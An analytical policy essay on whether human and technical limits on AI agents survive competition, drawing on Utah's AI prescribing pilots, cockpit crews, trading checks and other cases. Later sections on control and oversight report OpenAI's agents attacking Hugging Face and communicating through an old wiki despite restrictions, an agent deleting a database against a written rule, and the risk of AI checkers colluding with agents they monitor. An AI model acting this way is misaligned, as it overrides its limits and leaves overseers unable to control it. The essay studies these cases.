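Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even when no physician has reviewed it. In its published answers, the state says that named professionals are responsible and that their licensing standards have not changed. But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A physician who reviews a renewal does more than serve as its named prescriber, so this protection will presumably matter most after phase 1.

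Injured patients can still sue, and the state says companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. But Mello found the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability for harmful errors. Without a review, the physician's signature would do little except satisfy pharmacies and insurers, which expect one. A named person helps prevent errors only if they see the decision, can refuse it and have something to lose by getting it wrong.

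The exemption also gives competitors a reason to ask for permission to leave out the physician. Utah has since approved renewal pilots by Legion Health, for psychiatric drugs, and by August AI. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), one advantage of such agreements is that they settle beforehand who is responsible. Outside a pilot, a pharmacist who filled an AI-approved renewal might break professional rules.

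### From renewals to first prescriptions

In September 2026, eight months after the first pilot opened, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI chooses a new treatment for the patient. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the pilot covers only creams and other topical drugs for adults with acne that isn't severe. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.

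The state describes stricter conditions, including two physicians for each early prescription and at least 95% agreement before prior review ends. It also requires the company to return to full human review after a severe adverse event or a critical system failure. This is a better safeguard than a promise to reconsider, because nobody has to convince others that the event was serious enough to slow the business down.

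Utah has approved each extension openly, so this is not delegation creep in the usual sense. However, Utah allowed AI to start treatments before the state had strong evidence about AI renewals. That sequence is easier to defend because acne creams carry less risk than many of the drugs Doctronic renews.

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, questions whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe and whether Nolla's system needs approval as a medical device. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. For now, the effect of the federal limit depends partly on whether the agency chooses to enforce it.

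The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved it. Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's, and Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

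## What separates limits that held from limits that fell

American law still requires a licensed prescriber, but airliners no longer carry a flight engineer and nobody reads each stock order before it reaches an exchange. The table compares the main limits from all eight cases.

| Limit | Main pressure | What happened | Who decided | How long any rollback lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each command in Claude Code | Convenience | Nominal for many users, then replaced by a machine check | Users, then Anthropic | No rollback |
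| Time to cancel deletions ordered by programs at Railway | Convenience | Missing, then added after a failure | Railway | Seven months so far |
| Peer review for access to Amazon's live systems | Speed | Skipped, then made compulsory | Amazon | No known withdrawal |
| Human review of agents' work at AI companies | Speed and volume | Largely replaced by machine checks | The companies | No rollback |
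| Anthropic's promise to pause even if rivals didn't | Rivalry | Removed | Anthropic | No rollback |
| Third cockpit crew member | Cost | Removed | Regulators, airlines and unions | A rule of 1948 lasted 17 years |
| Second airline pilot | Cost | Held | Regulators | None needed |
| Two people in the cockpit at all times | Extra work, doubts about security | Adopted, relaxed, then restored as advice | Airlines and EASA | About two years in Germany; restored in May 2026 |
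| Second operator in Uber's test cars | Cost | Removed, then restored | Uber | Unclear; Uber gave up the unit after two years |
| Safety driver at Cruise | Cost and rivalry | Removed, then restored | Cruise, after California suspended its permits | Until the project closed |
| Safety driver at Waymo and Tesla | Cost | Removed | The companies, with a permit where states require one | No rollback |
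| Human check of each stock order | Speed and rivalry | Replaced by machine limits | Markets and brokers, then the SEC | Human checks never returned; legal limits have lasted 15 years |
| Officer's check of welfare debts in Australia | Budget savings | Removed, nominal from 2017, then a stricter rule on evidence | The government, under pressure from lawsuits | Seven years so far |
| Human check of fraud findings in Michigan | Budget savings | Removed, then restored | The state agency | 11 years so far, though perhaps partly nominal |
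| Human decision to launch nuclear weapons | Short warning times | Held | Governments | None needed |
| Licensed prescriber | Cost | Held, with exceptions on trial in Utah | Congress and the states | None needed |

Sixteen limits are too few to separate the possible explanations statistically, because the factors that might help a limit hold tend to occur together. For example, the law and a union both support the requirement for a second pilot, and accidents are highly visible. Comparisons within a case are more informative because most other factors stay the same.

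### Testing the explanations

People might keep a check more easily if they rarely have to perform it. That would explain why the check survived for nuclear launches but weakened for coding commands and stock orders, which are far more frequent. But Americans need billions of prescriptions a year, and each still requires a licensed person. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, even though it would have applied only in unusual circumstances. Frequency is a better guide to whether people pay attention when they perform a check. Pharmacists kept their legal role, but about half of those tested in Chicago sold dangerous combinations of drugs without a warning.

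Whether an action can be undone only partly explains which limits held. It shows where a company can safely drop a check, but companies often drop checks elsewhere. Programmers can restore an old file, so dropping approval for edits does little harm. But Uber removed the second operator from its test cars even though nobody can reverse a fatal crash.

Visible failures seem to speed up rollbacks. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, while courts and government agencies usually took years to force them to. This matches the contrast between Railway, which acted within days, and Robodebt.

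*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated government systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. In 31 cases the system was already in use. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of these, and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. However, both studies relied heavily on public sources, so they were more likely to find systems that had attracted publicity. Publicity may also not be enough, since Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers began reporting false debts nearly every day.

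A company that bears the loss itself has more reason to keep a limit. Robodebt fits this well, because recipients paid for the department's mistakes. Knight Capital is the counterexample, because it bore most of the loss from its accident but hadn't recognised the risk. Making one person accountable may not solve this problem. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that financial regulators in Britain and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does, but Knight's chief executive had personally signed a certificate about the firm's controls five months before the accident.

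Limits have held better when a rule binds every competitor. Permits, for example, largely explain why Tesla runs driverless taxis in Texas but not in California. Such a rule isn't always necessary, since nuclear powers have kept people in charge of launch without a binding treaty. It also doesn't guarantee careful checks. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American facilities, which compete for drivers but must apply the legal standard. It found that facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

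The rule removed the reward for skipping the test but left a reward for doing it badly. A law requiring an automated checker to approve agents' actions could have the same weakness, because customers would prefer a checker that rarely interrupts them. Regulators would have to confirm that each company has a checker and test how many harmful actions it misses.

Professional resistance can delay a change, but it hasn't decided the outcome by itself. The pilots' union lost its fight to keep a third crew member but has so far kept the second pilot. Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend its pilot program for prescriptions, and the state refused the next day.

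The cockpit also suggests that a human check lasts if the person adds something. The 1981 task force found no clear safety benefit from a third crew member, while a second pilot can take over if the first collapses. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. But Australia's welfare department removed officers from the process while they were catching errors, even though its own test showed that averaging rarely matched their calculations.

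The department could ignore that result because nobody outside it had to approve the change. Aircraft manufacturers do need outside approval, and EASA turned down solo cruise flights because nobody had shown them to be as safe, even though it hadn't found them dangerous. Who has to produce the evidence and who judges it therefore explains more of these cases than the value of the check alone. It doesn't explain nuclear launch, where governments answer to no outside judge. The standard of evidence matters too, since Utah initially agreed to end prior review after only 250 patients. This explanation is based on the same cases it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on others.

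AI companies mostly judge their own evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but reports finding no public record of who would withdraw it. Anthropic's monitors may also flag a change only after it is in the codebase.

### Rivalry, convenience and better systems

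The best evidence that rivalry eroded limits comes from stock trading, where some brokers dropped their checks to match faster competitors. Anthropic cited its rivals when it gave up its promise to pause. At Amazon, Brandwine spoke of "the risk of falling behind", but he didn't connect it to any particular check. Self-driving car companies were clearly racing, but saving a driver's wages would have been reason enough to remove the driver.

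*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses an economic model to show that competition doesn't always lead firms to misbehave. In the model, markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. The absence of a safety driver might provoke such a reaction where a missing approval step in billing software would not.

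Agencies in Australia and Michigan loosened limits to save money, even though they had no competitors. Many Claude Code users did so for convenience. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. Users may also give up sandboxes for convenience, even though sandboxes limit an agent without needing human attention. Anthropic's engineers describe them as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

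In a few cases the technology had improved enough to justify less human involvement. Examples are the move to two-pilot crews and, at least on the injury evidence, Waymo's removal of its safety drivers. For Claude Code, the evidence concerns the software that reviews commands, not the agent that proposes them. Stock traders could no longer check each order because programs became too fast, and Knight's losses show that the programs had not become reliable.

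### How long corrections last

Companies that become more cautious after an accident often relax again. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler followed 146 drug companies for *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a medicine for safety reasons. Afterwards they applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but the extra caution then declined.

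The researchers blame staff turnover, new leaders, pressure from investors and complacency after a long period without errors. Patents and publications measure attention to safety only indirectly, and a company might publish more trials just to save a drug in trouble. Still, the pattern fits Rasmussen's view that safety campaigns work only while they continue.

Staff may forget an accident within a few years. Barry Throness interviewed employees about incidents in his company's safety database and found that their memories of an incident were almost completely gone after three years, according to *How to Communicate Accidents*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. One company is weak evidence for a general rule. But if Amazon's engineers forget as quickly, few will remember the December 2025 outage by the end of 2028, and peer review may look like a pointless delay. Railway's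 48-hour delay should be safer, because it works whether or not anyone remembers PocketOS.

A law doesn't depend on employees' memories either, but a new government can weaken it. Claims Journal's *Disaster-Born Safety Rules Topple With Others in Trump Rollback* (2019) reported that the Trump administration had weakened American safety measures proposed or adopted after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (2010), the Fukushima nuclear accident (2011) and an oil train explosion in Canada (2013). This was less than ten years after the earliest of these disasters, and the Market Access Rule has already lasted longer than that.

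A correction in one place may also leave the same system running elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues report that the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen. A month later, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other police forces.

### What the comparison leaves out

These cases are well known, usually because something went wrong, which makes rollbacks look more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies drop an approval step. Ten have a serious failure, five of those failures reach the news, and four of those five companies restore the step. In the news reports, 80% of companies restored it, but only four of the 1,000 are known to have done so. The reports would also leave out any company that kept its check and never had an accident.

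In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) report different reasons for abandoning AI systems depending on where the cases came from. They searched a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms and found 91 (about 4%) in which an organisation abandoned an AI system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. The most common reasons in those projects were development difficulties, such as poor data or weak performance. The survey was small, but it suggests that public records overstate the role of scandal.

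Chappidi and Singh left out systems that their owners had updated or brought back into use, so a company that cut an agent's permissions and kept using it wouldn't count. The 4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often companies restore human control. I know of no comparable count of restored approval steps.

The evidence on AI agents also covers only about two years, and much of it comes from companies that sell agents or security products.

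*The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports one of the few surveys that repeated its questions. The results come from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to IT systems. The share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share that let agents take such actions with no person involved rose from 11% to 26%.

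Krishna doesn't give the number of respondents. Chance could plausibly explain the fall in human review if each round had 50 organisations, but almost certainly not if each had 500. The two rounds may also have reached different kinds of organisation. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the action, which can catch a bad payment only once it has been made.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. A company can hesitate and still go ahead, so this figure is compatible with JumpCloud's. Tracking the settings that the same companies actually use each year would give better evidence than either survey.

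## Whether erosion defeats the claim

Several writers predicted that competition would wear down the limits on AI agents before most companies had any agents to limit. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. The limits on an agent are choices, so the people who made them can loosen them.
2. Competitors gain on anyone who keeps a costly limit.
3. No company or country can make its competitors keep the limit too.

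They conclude that deployment choices won't keep agents in bounds for long.

That conclusion also assumes that nothing effective and less burdensome replaces the limits people drop. Stock traders stopped checking each order, but the software limits that replaced those checks add only milliseconds. A daily cap on an agent's refunds also adds very little burden per action, so a competitor gains little by removing it. The argument therefore applies most strongly to limits that take people's time.

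### Four forms of the objection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, copying, and differences in how often each variant gets copied. AI agents vary, companies copy the ones that do well, and an agent that does more without asking will often do better commercially. Over many rounds, agents that take over more human work become more common, even if no manager wants that result.

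This explains how delegation can creep without anyone deciding how much to delegate overall. But selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and people can change the rewards. California's permit rules, for example, have kept Tesla from charging for driverless rides there. Hendrycks also proposes limiting agents and creating institutions that encourage cooperation, so he doesn't think the outcome is inevitable.

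*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if deployment choices limited every agent's permissions and every agent stayed within them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, they need people less. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax.

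In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about gradual harms such as the concentration of power. They think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no economy has come close to running without human labour.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) recommends a limit but doesn't predict what will happen to limits. It ranks systems by how much control the user gives up and argues that the risks to people grow at each level. The highest level is an agent that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. A developer who refuses to build one may lose customers to a developer who doesn't, so the recommendation probably needs legal enforcement. A single scale can also mislead, because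 the approval an agent needs and the permissions it has can change separately. For example, an unsupervised agent in a sandbox may be safer than a supervised one that has the password to a live database.

Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly when mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, replied that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show how quickly people adopt AI but not how much authority they give it, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still signs the prescription.

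The group's more serious objection is that outside limits will stop working as AI improves. It accepts that they are valuable while AI is close to human ability, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed there. It compares limiting AI beyond that level to espionage. A company can rely on its spam filter because the filter isn't working against it, but an intelligence agency can't assume that about its staff, so it has to make sure they are loyal as well as restrict what they can access.

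### What Narayanan and Kapoor reply

Narayanan and Kapoor never relied on people approving every action, so they don't regard losing that approval as losing control. They also point out that inspections, liability and certification have ended races to the bottom before. Garment factories, meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies once competed by cutting safety, because customers and workers couldn't judge the danger and the companies didn't pay for most of the harm.

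These races were slow to end, though. The US Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, but boilers kept exploding, and it didn't pass a much stronger law until 1852. By comparison, Anthropic moved most of its products to automated approval in seven months.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a counterexample. TikTok pressured other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the possible harms. It is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm, whereas a car crash is easy to trace. AI agents will cause harms of both kinds. Investigators can use logs to find out within hours which agent deleted a database. But if thousands of purchasing agents each pay slightly too much, it may be impossible to tell which permission was to blame.

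In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect control without alignment to be especially hard. But a year later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that controlling agents "is not a solved problem". They cited other incidents from OpenAI's evaluations, in which agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions and attacked a software repository. They admitted that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve at cybersecurity and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

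They are now "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, provided there is enough investment in research, usable tools and organisational changes that make companies use them. This claim is weaker than their 2025 one. It depends on companies spending time and money on safety, which competition discourages, and this dependence explains why they now put more weight on liability and governance standards.

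In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced in their first tests. They want many kinds of defence, including alignment, and think society has most neglected resilience, the ability to cope with developments nobody expected. This brings them closer to the AI Futures Project, but the two groups still disagree about whether outside limits can constrain a system far more capable than people.

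### Whether one AI system can limit another

An automated check that replaces human approval can still count as a human limit. A broker's credit limit clearly does, because a person chose the number and the software only compares each order with it. Claude Code's classifier has more discretion because it has to infer what the user meant to allow. It is a human limit only to the extent that people decide what it should block, test whether it blocks those things, and can replace it.

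An AI checker may also share the faults of the agent it checks. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 1%. But if both always miss the same 5% of harmful actions, and their other mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about 5.3%. The second checker then catches about half of what the first misses, instead of nine-tenths. The same problem arises between an agent and its checker. If they are similar models, the checker may misread an instruction the same way the agent did, and so treat the agent's action as permitted.

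Planted commands may not reveal faults that a classifier shares with the agent it checks, because the commands don't come from the agent's own misunderstandings. Anthropic's classifier missed a larger share of real overreaching actions than of planted commands. Shared faults would produce this pattern, though the sample of real actions was small and the tests differed in other ways.

A supervising agent can also fail when conditions change. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly because staff talked it into steep discounts. Results improved substantially in Anthropic's offices with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

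A company can reduce the overlap by buying its checker from a different developer, or by using fixed limits that don't require interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. None of these methods fully addresses the AI Futures Project's worry that a checker might knowingly help the agent. No checker did so in the cases described here, but OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another when they weren't supposed to.

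### Whether people can take the work back

Restoring human review requires people who have the time and skill to do it. Suppose ten engineers used to write 300 code changes a week, and their agents now write 3,000. If each review takes 20 minutes and the team works 400 hours a week, the engineers could review at most 1,200 changes, even if they did nothing else. Restoring full review would therefore cut their output by at least 60%, a drop that customers who had come to rely on the faster pace would notice.

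A reversal is possible even when companies depend on a technology. In March 2019, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes and kept it grounded for 20 months, even though airlines had planned their schedules around it. The airlines had other aircraft, and pilots who could fly them. A company that uses agents needs a similar fallback, such as staff who still do some of the work themselves.

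Technical limits are easier to restore. Railway didn't need to hire anyone to give its customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, and a company that knows what an agent needs can replace a password that gives broad access with a narrower one in an afternoon. But if other work has come to depend on the old password, finding out what access is needed may take much longer.

### Whether warnings come early enough

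Narayanan and Kapoor's natural check relies on failures serious enough to get attention but mild enough to recover from. They think the incidents of 2026 fit this description, partly because the agents were "incompetent at hiding their traces". According to McKee's *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a panel set up under a UN mandate called the attack an early warning of one way people could lose control. METR judged that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, which suggests that such mild warnings may not continue.

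An early warning is useful only if someone acts on it before the stakes rise. Knight Capital responded to a trading mistake by fixing only that fault, and ten months later it had a far more expensive accident. If the worst damage an agent could do doubles every six months, it will barely have grown by the time a company corrects a problem within days. It will be 64 times as large for a government that takes three years, about as long as Australia took to act on complaints about Robodebt.

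Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2025 essay that some failures might not be survivable. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. The developer's bankruptcy would then be "little consolation". They propose avoiding such concentrations of power and strengthening defences outside the AI companies. That would reduce the danger, but it also means accidents can't be the main way of learning about the worst risks. Those risks need limits set in advance, just as regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers.

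### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The system must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

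The article generally requires two people to confirm each result for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, it only protects people's ability to intervene. It therefore supports the weak version of the claim about deployment choices more than the strong one.

Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but many don't count as high-risk. The billing agent, for example, would probably fall outside the listed uses. The list does include AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but Robodebt might still not have been covered, because its fixed arithmetic may not have qualified as AI.

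Gardhouse and colleagues find a larger gap between the company that provides a system and the company that deploys it. The provider must build in or specify oversight measures. The deployer must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous, but Gardhouse and colleagues don't think the Act clearly requires it to implement complex measures. A company could therefore buy an agent with good controls and use few of them.

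They also doubt that the controls would always work. Someone has to recognise the danger before anyone can press a stop button, and recognising it is hard when several agents act faster than a person can follow. Returning a system to a safe state is impossible if the agent has already done something irreversible. Providers also need detailed information about the underlying model, but the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough of it.

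These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the first deadline, the Council of the EU gave final approval to postponing them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. One of the main reasons was a delay in the technical standards that companies need to be able to comply.

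### Who answers for an agent in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, plans to apply its existing powers to AI agents. On 25 September 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Ferguson said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that companies' liability under consumer protection law extends to what their agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

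Ferguson's description doesn't fit every case. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke a written rule. But Brinsa points out that it never exceeded the access people had given it, so there are still people who can answer for the damage.

Deciding how much each company should pay is harder, because PocketOS, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic all had some part in the deletion. If a court divided the loss equally among them, each would bear 25%. In the earlier model of two competing firms, a company with that share keeps human review if it has no rival but drops it if it has one. Liability may therefore achieve little if each company expects to pay only a small share.

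Ferguson may also be more willing to pursue companies that deploy agents than those that develop the models. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider isn't liable merely because customers could misuse a product that also has lawful uses. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds important gaps in model developers' liability.

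Ferguson's remarks are not law, and no court has tested them in a case about agents. The FTC has since begun an industry-wide investigation, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make but faces harder questions when delegation becomes loss of control. Liability works less well for the worst harms, because companies can't afford to compensate for them.

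### Proposals to pace AI research

McKee reports that the leaders of the largest AI companies now publicly accept that none of them can slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but outlined common rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

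The wait would be an approval step for a whole model instead of a single command. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would take up a third to half of that time, so a company that waited alone would fall well behind.

A waiting period is useful only if people spend it checking. At Anthropic's August rate of about 50 transcripts a week, people would read roughly 640 during a 90-day wait. McKee proposes that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it, and that a supervisor have the authority to stop the work. Without that authority, the wait could become another approval in name only.

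Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", accusing established companies of shaping regulation to suit themselves. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development.

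These suspicions are reasonable, because Anthropic could afford assessments that might ruin a small competitor. But a rule can benefit the companies that ask for it and still protect the public. Large brokers stood to gain from the Market Access Rule, and other investors also benefited. The details of Amodei's plan matter more than his motives. A wait that applied only to much stronger models would not burden most small developers, whereas requiring expensive assessments from every developer would favour the largest companies. The government could also impose the wait directly, so competitors wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to agree on it.

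McKee thinks companies shouldn't wait for such a law. Almost all of fifty older mechanisms for controlling powerful organisations or technologies began when one party adopted a rule without waiting for the others. This is good evidence that one company can start a rule, but not that it can keep one. Anthropic made its promise to pause without waiting for other companies, but later dropped it because of its competitors.

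### The strong and the weak version

The objection largely succeeds against the strong version of the claim, in which people keep approving agents' individual actions. Approval takes people's time, so rivals and impatient users have a reason to remove it, and neither Article 14 nor Ferguson's position would generally require it. Approval can still survive where the law requires it or where there are few decisions to approve.

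The weak version, in which some effective limit survives, is more plausible because several useful limits burden companies too little for competition to threaten them. But it can no longer rely mainly on market forces, which did not lead OpenAI to take basic precautions. It now depends on whether companies invest in control and whether governments make them do so before a failure too large to recover from.

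OpenAI's evaluations could also count against the claim more directly. The attack on Hugging Face mostly shows neglect, but the agents that communicated through an old wiki are a harder case because restrictions prohibited this. If OpenAI had only told them not to do it, they broke a written instruction, as the agent at PocketOS did. If they got around a technical barrier that OpenAI had seriously tried to enforce, its choices no longer determined what the agents could do.

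The weak version is also less secure once an agent operates outside the company that runs it. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents that share a platform under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. The software company can keep its billing agent in a sandbox. If it sends a purchasing agent to negotiate with strangers' agents, it can cap what its own agent spends, but it can't set limits on the others.
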